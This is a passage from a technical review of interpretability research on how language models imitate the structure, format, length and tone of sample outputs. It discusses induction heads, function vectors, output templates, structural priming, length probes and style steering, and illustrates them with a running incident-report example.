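The predictions for ablation are least certain for invented names, which may behave more like random tokens than like words. To study unwanted copying directly, researchers would need to ablate heads only on prompts where the model makes the mistake. If removing the token heads turned "Dana Whitlock" into "Omar Reyes", token-level copying would have caused the error. If the report still credited the engineer from the billing outage, the model would have taken the person from the samples as well as the name. The "Alice Johnson" prompts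 would be convenient to start with, since the model is small and two versions of it made the identical error.

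## Imitation of structure and format

An answer can take three layers of structure from a sample output: the labels and separators, the pattern of slots, and the construction of the sentences. In the mail report, the labels and separators are "Summary", "Cause", "Next step", the colons and the full stops. The slots hold a person and a repair, then a cause, then a remedy. The construction is a choice between wordings with the same meaning. "Omar Reyes restarted the mail relay at 11:32" puts the person first and the time last, as both samples do, but "At 11:32 Omar Reyes got the mail relay going again" would report the same facts. Exact matching can supply most of the labels, but it cannot supply slots or constructions by itself, because the words that fill them differ between reports.

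### Labels and separators

If each word in a label is one token, the labels of one report take seven tokens, four words and three colons. An induction head can supply four of them from exact matches, because in both samples a colon follows "Summary", "Cause" and "step", and "step" follows "Next". It may also supply "Summary", if a line break comes before that word in the samples and again at the start of the answer. In that case only "Cause" and "Next" remain. Both follow a full stop, so matching the full stop alone does not determine which of them comes next.

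This kind of copying reproduces content as well as layout. When the model has written "Cause: a", the only exact match in the samples is "Cause: a full disk", so the head promotes "full" even though the correct word from the notes is "faulty". If token-level copying mainly explains how the model reproduces labels, wrong words from the samples should appear most often just after labels. A researcher could test this by counting such errors in a few hundred generated reports, without looking inside the model.

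### Rules over slots

To fill slots with new content, a model needs a rule that holds whatever the words are. Yang, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models*, studied a simple rule of this kind in Llama3-70B. Each prompt had two complete triples of random tokens and a third with its last token missing, and all three followed either the pattern ABA or ABB. With ordinary words in place of random tokens, an ABA prompt might read "lamp fork lamp, tree sock tree, door milk", with "door" as the right continuation. The model answered correctly 95% of the time. Strict induction fails on this task because "milk" does not appear earlier in the prompt, so there is no token after an earlier "milk" to copy.

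The researchers propose that three groups of attention heads produce the answer in turn. In early layers, symbol abstraction heads attend from the last token of each complete triple to the token it repeats, and pass on that token's place in the triple instead of its identity. In the middle layers, symbolic induction heads use this information at the end of the prompt to predict which place the next token should come from, in this case the first. Retrieval heads in later layers find the token in that place, "door", and raise its probability.

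To isolate the middle step, the researchers needed two prompts with the same right answer. Shortened to one complete triple, these could be "lamp fork lamp, tree sock" and "fork lamp lamp, sock tree". Both continue with "tree", but the first repeats the opening token and the second the middle one. The researchers inserted a head's output from the second prompt into the run on the first. If the head carries the word "tree", the answer should stay the same. If it carries something like "repeat the middle token", the answer should move towards "sock". A small set of heads in the middle layers shifted the answer in this second way.

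Ablation supported the account. When the researchers removed the highest-scoring heads of any of the three kinds, the probability of the right answer quickly fell to zero. When they instead removed the lowest-scoring heads from the same layers, they had to remove almost all the heads in the model to lower the probability as much. These results come from 20 prompts for one task in one model.

Yang and colleagues found that a head's prefix-matching score barely predicted its score as a symbolic induction head (a correlation of 0.13). This is evidence against the idea that symbolic induction heads are ordinary induction heads doing the fuzzy matching that Olsson and colleagues proposed. The symbolic induction score correlated much more strongly (0.82) with the causal score for function vectors, and Yang and colleagues conclude that symbolic induction heads and function-vector heads are essentially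 the same. If so, a function vector could arise as the output of a rule that operates on positions instead of words. The conclusion may be too broad, though, because the researchers calculated both scores on ABA and ABB prompts. The result shows that two causal measures pick out the same heads on one task, but not whether those heads also handle antonyms or capitals.

The abstraction was also imperfect. The symbolic heads' outputs were similar mainly when two tokens had the same role, and to a lesser extent when the tokens themselves were the same. A head that applies a slot rule could therefore also pass on a little information about the specific name "Dana".

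In an incident report, the closest case to an ABA rule would be a slot that repeats an earlier one. Suppose each sample ended by naming an owner for the next step, always the person who fixed the fault, and the two samples named Dana Whitlock and Lena Ortiz. After "Owner:", exact copying promotes "Dana" and "Lena", while an ABA rule gives "Omar", who fixed the fault in the new report. The other slots are harder to explain this way. "A faulty update" belongs in the second slot because it is a cause, and it does not repeat any earlier token. Yang and colleagues tested only rules about which tokens are the same, so it is still a conjecture that a symbolic mechanism produces the order of person, cause and remedy.

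### One task in several layouts

Researchers usually extract a function vector from prompts that share a layout, so the vector could encode the layout along with the task. Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson (2026), in *Causality ≠ Invariance*, tested this with seven relations, including antonyms, plurals, and cause and effect. They posed each relation as open questions in English, open questions in another language, and English multiple-choice questions with four lettered options. They tested four models with between 7 and 72 billion parameters.

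In Llama 3.1 70B, function vectors from questions in the same format were very similar even when the tasks differed, with an average cosine similarity of 0.90. Vectors for the same task were nearly orthogonal (a similarity close to zero) when one came from open questions and the other from multiple-choice questions. The vectors still grouped by format when the model had to answer the multiple-choice questions with a word instead of a letter.

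The researchers then used the vectors for steering. Their test prompts showed three pairs for one relation, then two English–French translations, then a new word. On one prompt that began with antonyms and ended with "salty", the unsteered model gave the first piece of a French translation a probability of 49% and "sweet" 2%. These are the largest changes, in percentage points, after adding an antonym vector from each kind of prompt:

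| Prompts that supplied the vector | Function vector | Concept vector |
|---|---|---|
| Open questions, English | "sweet" +56 | "sweet" +49 |
| Open questions, French | "su" +31, "dou" +27 (beginnings of French words) | "sweet" +54 |
| Multiple choice, English | opening bracket +53 | "sweet" +35 |

In the multiple-choice examples, every answer begins with a bracket, as in "(d)". The test prompt had no lettered options, so an induction head had no earlier bracket to copy. A function vector can therefore supply a separator, which is the part of a layout that exact matching handles best. Both mechanisms may contribute when a model writes the colon after "Cause".

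The concept vectors in the table are sums over a different set of heads, which the researchers chose because they produced similar outputs whenever the relation was the same, whatever the layout. These are not the concept induction heads, which copy whole words. The two sets shared at most four of their top 20 heads in any model. Concept vectors steered more consistently across layouts, but in most cases more weakly, and they had almost no effect on prompts without examples. Opiełka and colleagues suggest that function vectors can start a task, while concept vectors can only strengthen one that the prompt already contains.

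The FV heads seem to work across layouts, although their output changes with the layout. The researchers recorded each head's output in one layout and inserted it into broken prompts in another. Between one and four of the five strongest heads were the same as in the standard ranking, and none was a concept-vector head. Inserting outputs from multiple-choice prompts raised the probability of the right answer to an open question by as much as 0.23. Inserting outputs from open questions into multiple-choice prompts raised it by at most 0.02, so the evidence for shared heads is weak where the target is multiple choice.

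This mixture is a drawback for anyone who wants a pure representation of "antonym". It could be an advantage for imitating a sample output, since a user who pastes in two incident reports usually wants both the task and the layout. Because of the mixture, a vector extracted from labelled reports might not work on the same reports written as plain paragraphs.

### Output templates

A more radical proposal is that the model represents the form of the answer and hardly any abstract task. An output template encodes that form (slots, separators, punctuation, number of tokens) without the content. Cheng and Zhang (2026) argue in *Single-Position Intervention Fails* that examples leave such templates in the model, spread across the tokens of the example answers. They worked mainly with Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, which has 28 layers, and used eight tasks, such as capitalising a word, repeating it, counting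 its letters and judging sentiment. Each prompt had five examples. They averaged the model's activations over ten prompts for one task, inserted the average into prompts for another task, and counted how often the model switched to the first task.

In the paper's best-known result, the prompts showed words repeated, as in "cat" and "cat cat", and the researchers inserted activity from examples of capitalising. When they replaced the activity at every token of the examples after layer 8, the model capitalised the new word in 96% of 50 tests. Replacing it only at the example answers gave 94%, and replacing it only at the example inputs gave 0%. Averaged over three task pairs, replacing it at ten of the roughly 19 answer tokens gave 10%, and replacing it at all of them gave 90%. The effect also depended on depth, with 15% at layer 4, 60% at layer 10 and 10% at layer 16.

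Unlike this pair, 43 of the 56 ordered task pairs showed no transfer. Seven pairs reached 50% or more, all of them among capitalising, repeating, counting letters and doubling a number. The paper reports an average of 16.7% over all 56 pairs, but the cells of its full matrix average about 12%.

Cheng and Zhang base the idea of templates largely on small changes of format:

| Answer in the supplying task | Answer in the receiving prompt | Transfer | Tests |
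|---|---|---|---|
| CAT | cat cat | 96% | 50 |
| CAT | CAT. | 0% | 10 |
| 5 | five | 0% | 10 |
| cat cat | cat, cat | 90% | 10 |
| positive / negative | good / bad | 100% | 20 |
| positive / negative | + / − | 55% | 20 |

A difference of one full stop reduced transfer to zero, even though the operation was the same. Cheng and Zhang conclude that activity transfers only between tasks with compatible templates. However, "CAT" looks closer to "CAT." than to "cat cat", so the results do not follow from any obvious measure of compatibility, and they identify the compatible tasks from the results themselves. They also propose that the number of output tokens is the key factor. The clearest evidence is that activity from "repeat the word" transferred perfectly to "repeat the word N times" when N was 2, and never when N was 3 or 4. But when N is 2, both tasks have the same correct answer, so a model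 that ignored the inserted activity would also score 100%. In a separate check, Cheng and Zhang found no significant relation between token counts and transfer.

The full-stop result has other weaknesses. Zero out of ten is compatible with a true rate of up to about 28%, by the method the paper uses for its larger samples. The full stop also adds a token to every example, which shifts the later positions, and the paper does not explain how the researchers aligned prompts of different lengths. Shuffling the positions cut transfer for the best pair from 95% to 55%, so misalignment alone can reduce transfer.

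The sentiment results fit copying at least as well as they fit templates. Under the paper's definition, 100% transfer means that the model wrote "positive" or "negative" although its own prompt used "good" and "bad". The inserted activity came from tokens that were themselves "positive" and "negative", so attention heads in later layers could have copied those words from the altered positions. Cheng and Zhang instead take the result as a sign that the template is abstract. The capitalising task is better evidence for that, because the answer is a word in capitals that appears nowhere in the examples.

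### Why one position was not enough

In these experiments, replacing activity at a single token never made the model switch tasks. The researchers tried the last token of the examples and the first token of the question at all 28 layers. This failed even though a simple probe could identify the task from the last example token with 100% accuracy. Function vectors and task vectors also act at one token, but they often succeed.

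This is easier in a prompt without examples, because the inserted vector is the only evidence of a task. In a five-example prompt, changing one example token leaves the rest intact, and the later layers can still extract the original task from them. This explains why altering one example token failed and why adding noise to the last one did no harm.

Competition from the examples cannot be the whole explanation, because Hendel and colleagues overrode one task with another while the examples were still in the prompt. They did this by replacing activity at the last token before the answer, where the model has already gathered what it needs from the examples. Cheng and Zhang tested the end of the examples, a separator and the beginning of the question, but not that last token, so their title is broader than their evidence. They found that noise at the first question token reduced accuracy by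 53–100% up to layer 14, but the noise may have kept the model from reading the question, which would make it fail at any task.

Cheng and Zhang offer a different explanation, that function vectors succeed because averaging over many prompts gathers the distributed information. But their own single-position test also used an average, taken over ten prompts, and it failed.

The experiments reasonably support the idea that example answers jointly carry the form of the answer in early layers, and that the model later collects this form near the point where it writes. The evidence that the model uses templates without any abstract task is much weaker. All four models have at most about 3 billion parameters, and the answers are one or two words long. The best pair transferred 90%, 60%, 90% and 40% of the time in those models, with ten tests each. The researchers acknowledge that they did not study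 summaries, translations or reasoning.

### Sentence constructions

English often has two constructions for the same event. "Omar sent the logs to Lena" uses the prepositional form, and "Omar sent Lena the logs" uses the double-object form. People who have just heard or used one form are more likely to use it again for a different event, which psychologists call structural priming. Researchers can use structural priming to study construction apart from meaning.

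Earlier studies of language models mostly compared probabilities for finished sentences. *Patterns of Priming in Production* (Pucci, Li and Sinclair, 2026) reports a 2024 finding by Jumelet and colleagues that models assign a construction a higher probability after reading it. The effect was larger when the two sentences shared words and for the less common construction. These results do not show what a model will write when it can use its whole vocabulary, and a construction can become more likely and still be rare.

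Pucci and colleagues therefore let seven models complete sentences. None of the models had training in following instructions, and the largest had 9 billion parameters. A prompt might consist of "The nurse gave a coat to the driver" and the beginning "The student sent the". In the main comparison, the two sentences had little or no vocabulary or meaning in common. In another, the new sentence began with a person from the old one ("The driver sent the"). These are the shares of completions in each form, averaged over the seven models:

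| Sentence before the new one | Prepositional form | Double-object form |
|---|---|---|
| None | 9.1% | 2.6% |
| One with neither form | 8.7% | 2.6% |
| One with the other form | 19.9% | 4.3% |
| One with the same form | 27.3% | 9.0% |
| One with the same form and a shared person | 33.3% | 21.2% |

Much of the increase occurs regardless of the construction. A double-object sentence more than doubled the share of prepositional completions, probably because a sentence about giving makes another act of giving more likely. The construction accounts for the difference between the third and fourth rows, 7.4 percentage points for the prepositional form and 4.7 for the double-object form. Every model differed in the same direction.

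Repeated words could explain part of what remains. A prepositional sentence contains "to" or "for", and a model with a general tendency to repeat tokens would write that word again, producing the construction. Exact induction would not do this, because "to" follows a different noun each time. The double-object form has no such marker word, so its rise from 4.3% to 9.0% is better evidence that models repeat the construction itself. In the last row, token-level copying could match the shared person, so that row cannot separate meaning from repetition.

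The researchers also checked whether the models were just repeating a sequence of word types, such as article, noun, "to", article, noun. About 70% of the primed completions were longer than the preceding sentence, so most were not exact repeats of its pattern. But 37% of the double-object completions and 26% of the prepositional ones were the same length as the preceding sentence, so these may have repeated its pattern.

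Primed completions also shared more vocabulary and meaning with the earlier sentence. In Phi-2, a 2.7-billion-parameter model, a measure of overlapping word sequences rose from 4.3 to 6.7 out of 100 when the completion used the same construction, and from 5.1 to 10.1 when the sentences shared a person. The researchers do not claim that the construction caused the shared vocabulary. Sentences with the same construction tend to share function words anyway, so part of the overlap comes from how the researchers sorted the completions.

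These numbers depend on an automatic classifier. On hand-labelled text from three of the models, it was right 86–90% of the time, largely because most completions had neither form and were easy to recognise. Only 50–72% of the sentences it labelled prepositional were correctly labelled. Such errors would matter most if they became more common after prepositional sentences, for example because the model then wrote more phrases with "to" of every kind. A separate analysis of 2,700 hand-labelled completions gave results in the same direction but was much less conclusive. When the earlier sentence was unrelated, the increase compared with having no earlier sentence was statistically reliable for the prepositional form in one of three models, and for the double-object form in none.

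### Steering a construction

Completions show that a construction carries over but not how. Zhou, McCoy and Frank (2026), in *Causal Interventions on Continuous Variables*, looked for activity that would produce the effect without an earlier sentence. They gave Llama-2-13B several sentences with the same verb and construction but different nouns, and recorded the residual stream at the verb of the last sentence, where the model is about to choose between the two forms. They averaged this activity over ten prompts and added it at the verb of a new sentence that stood alone. Their measure was the model's preference for the prepositional form:

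$$\text{preference} = \frac{p_{\text{prep}}}{p_{\text{prep}} + p_{\text{double}}}$$

where $p_{\text{prep}}$ and $p_{\text{double}}$ are the probabilities the model gives to the two versions of the sentence. If these were 0.003 and 0.002, for example, the preference would be 0.6.

From layer 15 of 40 onwards, vectors from prepositional sentences raised the preference and vectors from double-object sentences lowered it for all 22 verbs in the study. In layer 10, both kinds often moved it in the same direction. The new sentence had no text before it, so the model had nothing to copy, and the researchers left out cases where the verb was the same in both places. This is the best causal evidence that a model can carry a construction separately from particular words.

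Copying may still have helped to create the vector. In the recording prompts, the verb had appeared in every earlier sentence, so induction heads had an exact match at the token where the researchers recorded. Ablating the token induction heads before recording would show whether the vector depends on them, but Zhou and colleagues did not try this.

They did test whether the vector encodes how strongly each verb leans towards one form, a property called verb bias. They compressed the vectors to their 50 main directions of variation and used regression to find the direction $\beta$ along which the bias changes. The smallest edit that moves a vector $z$ from its predicted bias $\eta$ to a chosen value $\eta^*$ is

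$$z' = z + \frac{\eta^* - \eta}{\lVert\beta\rVert^2}\,\beta$$

With unedited vectors, a verb that leaned towards the prepositional form pushed the next sentence further towards that form. When the researchers reversed each verb's bias, this relation reversed too. When they gave all verbs the same extreme bias, the differences between verbs disappeared. The model was therefore using the bias information in the vector, which a probe alone could not have shown.

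The vectors did not reproduce one well-known feature of priming. In people, and in language models reading ordinary text, a construction has more influence when it is unexpected for its verb. The prepositional form should therefore have more influence when it appears with a verb that usually takes the double-object form. The vectors showed the opposite relation. Zhou and colleagues found that something like this surprise was present in the vectors from layer 15 onwards, and that editing it changed the model's preferences in the expected way, but adding the vector alone did not make use of it. They note that they recorded only at the verb, so activity at other tokens may contain what is missing.

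If the effect of surprise extends to whole reports, a sample that begins "Back at 14:20, thanks to Dana Whitlock: the billing queue" should influence the mail report more than a sample with the usual word order. A single vector of this kind would underestimate that influence.

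## Imitation of length and tone

A model that writes the mail report in 20 words, with no greeting or apology, has matched the length and tone of the samples. Neither property belongs to a single token, so an induction head can affect them only indirectly, by promoting tokens that end the text or make an apology unlikely.

### Three ways to stop at the right point

A model ends its answer by giving a high probability to an end marker, a special token that makes the software stop. Two 20-word samples could raise that probability near the twentieth word in three ways.

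Both incident reports close with a repair and a weekday, and one possibility is that the model copies that closing line along with whatever came after it. If the samples appear in the conversation as the model's own earlier answers, an end marker follows each of them, and an attention head that matches a weekday and a full stop could make that marker more likely. If the employee pastes both samples into one message, a line break and "Summary" follow the first report, so the same head would make the model more likely to start another report. Either way, the length of the answer depends on how soon the model reaches its closing line.

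The model could also form a target length before it starts writing, as part of a task-level representation. An output template might contain such a target, but Cheng and Zhang's evidence that templates fix the number of output tokens is weak, even for the one- or two-word answers they studied. Another reason for caution is that Li and colleagues found that activity at a single token transferred poorly on tasks that required counting.

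Finally, the model could keep a running count of what it has written. A count cannot end a text by itself because it needs a limit to compare with, so a running count and a target would probably work together. If $n$ is the number of words so far, $T$ the total and $r$ the number remaining, then

$$r = T - n$$

After "Next step:" in the mail report, $n$ is 15, $T$ is 20 and $r$ is 5. Any two of these quantities determine the third.

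The incident reports are a poor test of these ideas because filling their three short slots takes about 20 words whether or not the model represents length. Samples written as a single free-form paragraph, each with a different closing line, would be a better test.

### Counting up

Moon, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Length Representations in Large Language Models*, looked for a running count of tokens in models that were shortening single sentences. They recorded the output of several components in every layer at each generated token, then trained a small neural network to predict from these outputs how many tokens the model had written. Using the attention output of the second layer, the network explained 94–99% of the variation in this number for nearly every combination of model and prompt.

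Stating the desired length in the prompt did not make the count easier to read. In Llama-2-7B, the network explained 95% of the variation without any length instruction. A model needs some information about token order to process text, so the count may be a by-product that exists whether or not the model uses it to decide when to stop.

The researchers therefore changed the activity directly. They trained a separate predictor on each of the 5,120 units in the second-layer attention output of Llama-2-13B, then multiplied the most informative units by a positive or negative factor at every output token. Positive factors shortened the summaries and negative factors lengthened them, while scaling the least informative units had almost no effect. In one example, the unmodified model reduced a 22-word sentence about a footballer who might miss a match to 7 words. A factor of 10 cut this to 6 words,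 and a factor of −5 raised it to 10. A factor of −10 produced 19 words, which were the original sentence without its first three words, so in this case the extra length came from copying.

These directions are consistent with a running count, in which a unit's value grows with the number of tokens written. Multiplying that value by 10 should make later layers respond as if the summary were longer, so the model should stop sooner. Scaling the units only at the first output token did not control length, which also suggests that they act throughout the writing. Positive factors shortened the summaries only when the prompt gave the length of the original sentence, the number of tokens to keep and the number to delete. A count may have little effect on stopping when there is no clear limit, though Moon and colleagues did not test this explanation.

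The effect was much less general than the count itself. Scaling worked in Llama-2-7B and Llama-2-13B, but it worked in newer models with grouped-query attention only after the researchers had fine-tuned them on the task. None of the prompts contained sample outputs, so the experiments show how a model might respond to a stated length but not how it responds to the length of samples.

*When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen et al., 2025) studies a task closer to imitation, inserting line breaks in text of a fixed width. Claude 3.5 Haiku can do this although it receives tokens and not visible lines. The researchers found that the model adds up the lengths of the tokens on a line and represents the character count as a position along a curved path in its internal activity. Different features respond to different stretches of the path, much as place cells in animal brains respond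 to different locations. Attention heads then transform the count to estimate how many characters remain on the line.

Unless the prompt states the line width, the model can only infer it from earlier lines, which therefore work a little like samples. Line breaking is a good precedent for a mechanism that compares a count with a limit taken from the context. However, it concerns characters within a line, and a line break does not end the text. A model that keeps precisely to an 80-character line width could still be imprecise about writing a 20-word output.

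### Counting down

Merzouk, Carpov and colleagues (*How Much is Left?*, 2026) tried to predict the number of remaining tokens from the internal activity of three instruction-trained models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. They used linear probes, which only take a weighted sum of that activity and so cannot do much computation of their own. One probe uses the activity at the last token of the prompt to predict the total length of the answer before the model starts writing. A second uses the activity at each token of the answer to predict how many are left.

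They compared the second probe with two simpler methods. The first always gives the median number of remaining tokens for the dataset. The other takes the first probe's prediction of the total and subtracts one at every token, which is how a fixed target would behave. These are the average errors, in tokens, for Llama-3.1-8B:

| Type of answer | Constant guess | Countdown from the prompt | Probe at each token |
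|---|---|---|---|
| Counting down to zero | 117.8 | 4.8 | 4.4 |
| School maths | 70.2 | 44.0 | 36.6 |
| Competition maths | 151.2 | 123.3 | 109.9 |
| Multiple choice with reasoning | 172.5 | 123.3 | 123.6 |
| Long reasoning | 187.8 | 129.1 | 131.5 |
| Trivia | 61.1 | 60.9 | 50.1 |

Across the three models, the probe at each token beat the constant guess in all 20 combinations of model and dataset, and it beat the countdown by more than one token in 13. Activity during writing therefore often contains information about the remaining length that could not be read at the end of the prompt. This is some evidence against a length target fixed in advance, but the source of the extra information is uncertain. In a maths answer, for example, a phrase that introduces the result indicates that the end is near, and a probe could pick this up even if the model counts nothing.

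The errors at the end of the prompt look large partly because answer length is unpredictable. When the researchers drew ten answers to each school maths problem, the lengths differed from one another by about 35 tokens on average, so a probe that reads only the prompt cannot do much better than that. The probe's error was 42 tokens, compared with 59 for the constant guess. Simple features of the question, such as its length and vocabulary, were enough to get about half of this improvement.

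An error of 37 tokens is still too large to explain a 20-word mail report, which is probably not much longer than 37 tokens itself. The probes might be more accurate on short answers of uniform length, but the experiment included none apart from the counting tasks. A probe trained on one kind of text also does not always work on another. Probes trained on ordinary language beat the constant guess on a different dataset in 29 of 44 cases, and probes trained on counting did so in 2 of 28.

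The researchers then used the probe's weights to steer Llama-3.1-8B as it solved school maths problems, adding or subtracting the direction that predicts more remaining tokens at layer 24. The average answer ranged from 155 to 283 tokens, compared with 227 without steering. Steering at layers 8 and 16 gave erratic results, and in some settings most answers ran to the limit of 1,024 tokens. The researchers chose layer 24 after looking at all three, did not try random directions as a control and did not check whether the shorter answers were still correct. The direction can affect length, but it is unclear how specific the effect is.

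### What samples convey about length

*Beyond In-Context Learning* (Do, Duong and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models match the length of sample outputs. Five models summarised short dialogues, with five sample summaries in each prompt, all exactly 17 tokens long (counting words and punctuation marks). Fewer than 5% of the new summaries had 17 tokens, and using three or ten samples made no real difference.

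| Model | Average length | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, instruction-trained | 35 | 45 |
| Mistral-7B, instruction-trained | 50 | 56 |
| Mistral-7B | 88 | 145 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 272 | 379 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 281 | 265 |

An exact match is a harsh standard, since a summary of 18 tokens would satisfy almost any user. The average lengths are more informative, and even the best is twice the length of the samples. The large standard deviations show that some answers were extremely long, which raises the averages. Part of the problem for the models without instruction training may be that they fail to stop, rather than that they can't write briefly. The researchers note that Qwen2.5-7B copied the dialogue instead of summarising it.

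The study does not report how long the summaries were with longer samples, so it cannot show how much the samples moved summary length toward their own. The *LittleLearner* experiment varied sample length and found that longer samples led to longer output. Samples therefore seem to influence output length without determining it. People also use samples to get shorter answers. For example, *Brevity is the soul of sustainability* (2025) gives a model ten sample questions with reference answers to help it choose a length for the next answer.

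Explicit instructions about length can work better than samples alone. Adding a short instruction to maintain the samples' length or number of sentences made the instruction-trained Mistral model match them more often. Do and colleagues then automatically built guidelines from a few dozen training examples, giving the minimum, maximum and average length of the reference answers. On dialogue summaries, the guideline alone raised Mistral's score for overlap with the reference from 22.2 to 27.6, about as much as samples did (27.1). On a text simplification task, however, adding length guidelines to the samples lowered the score from 39.5 to 29.5.

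A model may be able to write at the right length even when neither samples nor instructions get it to do so. In *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* (2025), the language model Gemma never met a request for 400–600 or 600–1,000 words on the test instructions. The researchers then trained a new word to replace "ensure" in the request, and many more answers fell within the range. Gemma could already write longer answers, but the ordinary wording had failed to elicit them. *Can LLMs Track Their Output Length?* (2026) instead gives the model an outside counter. The model writes a special tag to check its length, and software fills in the number of tokens so far.

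### Tone words and manner

Suppose the company's reports were chatty instead of clipped: "Hi all, Dana got billing going again, phew!" If the mail report also opens with "Hi all" and ends with "phew", token-level copying is enough to explain it. If it says "Good news on the email front, folks", the model has kept the chatty tone but used different words. A simple test is to use one set of tone words in the samples, delete those words from every output, and ask a judge to sort the remaining text into chatty and clipped. If the judge succeeds, the model has done something more general than reuse the samples' words. Those words can still help by making related words more likely, in the way Pucci and colleagues observed for repeated constructions.

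A clipped tone is harder to attribute because there may be no tone words to remove. The labels alone could produce it, since a model that writes "Cause" immediately after the first sentence leaves no room for an apology. An experiment on tone should use samples without labels, or give the chatty and clipped samples the same labels.

### Vectors for sentiment, behaviour and persona

Yang, Cho and Inoue (2025), in *Localizing Task Recognition and Task Learning in In-Context Learning*, took vectors from prompts with examples and used them to steer whole pieces of text. They first separated two functions of attention heads in classification tasks. Task-recognition heads help the model identify the set of possible labels, such as "positive" and "negative". Task-learning heads help it choose the right label from that set. If $a$ is a head's output at the last token and $w_y$ is the vector with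 which the model scores the label $y$, the two scores are

$$\text{TR} = \lVert \operatorname{Proj}_{Y}\, a \rVert \qquad \text{TL} = \frac{\operatorname{mean}_{y' \neq y^*}\; a \cdot (w_{y^*} - w_{y'})}{\lVert \operatorname{Proj}_{Y}\, a \rVert}$$

where $\operatorname{Proj}_{Y}\, a$ is the part of the output that lies in the space spanned by the label vectors, and $y^*$ is the right label. The first score measures how strongly a head points towards the labels as a group. The second measures how much of that favours the right one.

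In Llama-3-8B, removing the top 3% of task-recognition heads cut the share of answers that were permitted labels from nearly 100% to about 20%. Removing the same share of task-learning heads lowered accuracy by about 30% but had a much smaller effect on whether answers were permitted labels. Induction heads overlapped mainly with task-recognition heads, and removing them had a similar effect.

The researchers then asked the model to write positive or negative film reviews of up to 30 words. They built vectors from the outputs of each kind of head on prompts with sample reviews, added them to prompts without samples, and had another model rate the results for sentiment and coherence. Vectors from task-learning heads improved the ratings more than vectors from task-recognition heads or random heads. So the heads most like induction heads were not the most useful for steering open-ended text.

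This experiment moves a vector from prompts with samples to prompts without them, but it is weak evidence about tone. The prompts with samples also contained the word "positive" or "negative", so the vector may have carried that instruction as well as anything it took from the reviews. Sentiment also differs from tone, because it is a judgment of the film, and two writers who dislike a film equally can write in a clipped or a chatty style. The researchers acknowledge that the task is fairly simple and that a language model wrote the sample reviews.

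A vector can also control a broader manner of answering. In *Task Vectors, Learned Not Extracted*, Yang, Cho and colleagues (2025) used questions with two possible answers, one favouring an immediate reward and the other a larger reward later. They added a vector to the middle layer of Llama-3.1-8B and, rather than extracting it from prompts, adjusted it by gradient descent until the model's answers favoured the immediate reward. Another model rated the free-text answers for short-sightedness. The trained vector scored higher than a prompt with examples, and higher than a function vector and a task vector extracted from such prompts.

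Adding the trained vector once can put the model into a behavioural mode for a whole answer. This is weak evidence about imitation, because training optimised the vector directly for the right answers and could have found a direction that examples never activate. The results for the extracted vectors are more relevant because those vectors came from prompts with examples. They did no better than the examples themselves.

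Persona vectors come from instructions. *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (2026) covers 53 personality traits. For each trait $t$, the researchers instruct a model to show it in one set of answers, $D^+$, and to avoid it in another, $D^-$. They average the activity at layer $\ell$ over the tokens of each answer and subtract:

$$v_{t,\ell} = \frac{1}{|D^+|}\sum_{x \in D^+} h_\ell(x) \;-\; \frac{1}{|D^-|}\sum_{x \in D^-} h_\ell(x)$$

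Adding the vector while the model writes pushes its answers towards the trait. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) explains that the original method brought out the trait with a system prompt, a standing instruction that comes before the conversation. The same subtraction would give a vector for clipped writing. But because the average is taken over the answer's tokens, the vector could contain traces of particular words as well as a general style.

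A persona vector is derived from instructions, so it may not respond to sample outputs. Davidson and colleagues found that function vectors from instructions and from examples came largely from different attention heads. If two clipped incident reports given as samples moved the model's activations along a "clipped" vector, that would be useful evidence linking the samples to the vector, but it would still be a correlation.

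### Writing like a particular person

Behavioural tests show how much of an author's manner samples convey. Wang, Tripto and colleagues (2025), in *Catch Me If You Can?*, gave six language models five texts by one person and a summary of a sixth text, which the model then had to write in that person's style. The 400 authors wrote news articles, emails, forum posts and blogs. The researchers trained classifiers on the authors' real texts and checked whether the true author was among a classifier's top five guesses. Gemini 2.0 Flash, one of the stronger models, gave these results:

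| Type of text | Summary only | Summary and five samples | Author's own text |
|---|---|---|---|
| News | 87.7% | 92.2% | 94.9% |
| Email | 28.9% | 59.6% | 79.8% |
| Forum posts | 19.1% | 35.6% | 89.7% |
| Blogs | 19.6% | 44.3% | 95.5% |

Samples helped in every genre, but the forum and blog imitations remained far from the authors' own writing. The high scores for news are mostly not due to imitation. The model reached 87.7% without seeing any samples, probably because each journalist covers particular topics and the summary revealed the topic. A second kind of classifier, which judges whether two texts have the same author, accepted only 21.3% of Gemini's blog imitations with samples and 10.4% without.

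Some of the improvement could come from copying. Emails often end with a fixed sign-off, and repeating it makes the author easier to identify. The researchers also suggest that Gemini did relatively well on informal text because authors there differ in their use of characters such as "#" and "!", which a model can reuse exactly. They did not separate the effect of these characters from that of broader features of style.

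Increasing the number of samples from two to ten changed the results very little. Choosing samples on the same topic as the new text made the results worse, and for emails the share of correct attributions fell from 69% to 36%. The researchers think that samples from a narrow range of topics show too little of how an author's writing varies. The models date from 2024 and 2025, so newer ones may do better. The study had no human judges.

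As with length, a description can work better than the text it describes. In *Interpreting Style Representations via Style-Eliciting Prompts*, Kim and Jurgens (2026) used a model trained to give texts by the same author similar representations, and taught a decoder to turn these representations into instructions such as "use short, punchy words". They trained the decoder on 1.8 million answers generated from known combinations of 1,010 style features. When a language model followed the decoded instructions, the style distance between its writing and a human reference text was 26.1% smaller than when it received the reference text directly. This distance is computed from style representations, which are also the decoder's input, so the measure may favour the decoded instructions. The result still suggests that models can produce many styles they do not pick up from a sample.

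### Do samples act through these representations?

The steering experiments suggest that models have usable representations of length, sentiment and persona, but sample outputs could influence the answer by another path. To test whether the samples act through these representations, a researcher would have to change the samples, record how the model's internal activity changes, and then transfer only that change to another run.

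For length, the researcher could prepare two prompts for the same mail report, one with 20-word samples and one with 60-word samples. The samples would be free paragraphs with varied endings, so that the model could not copy a closing line. Let $u$ be a length direction, scaled to have a length of 1. At a chosen layer, the researcher replaces only the part of the activity $h$ that lies along $u$ with its value from the prompt with long samples:

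$$h' = h + (u \cdot h_{\text{long}} - u \cdot h)\,u$$

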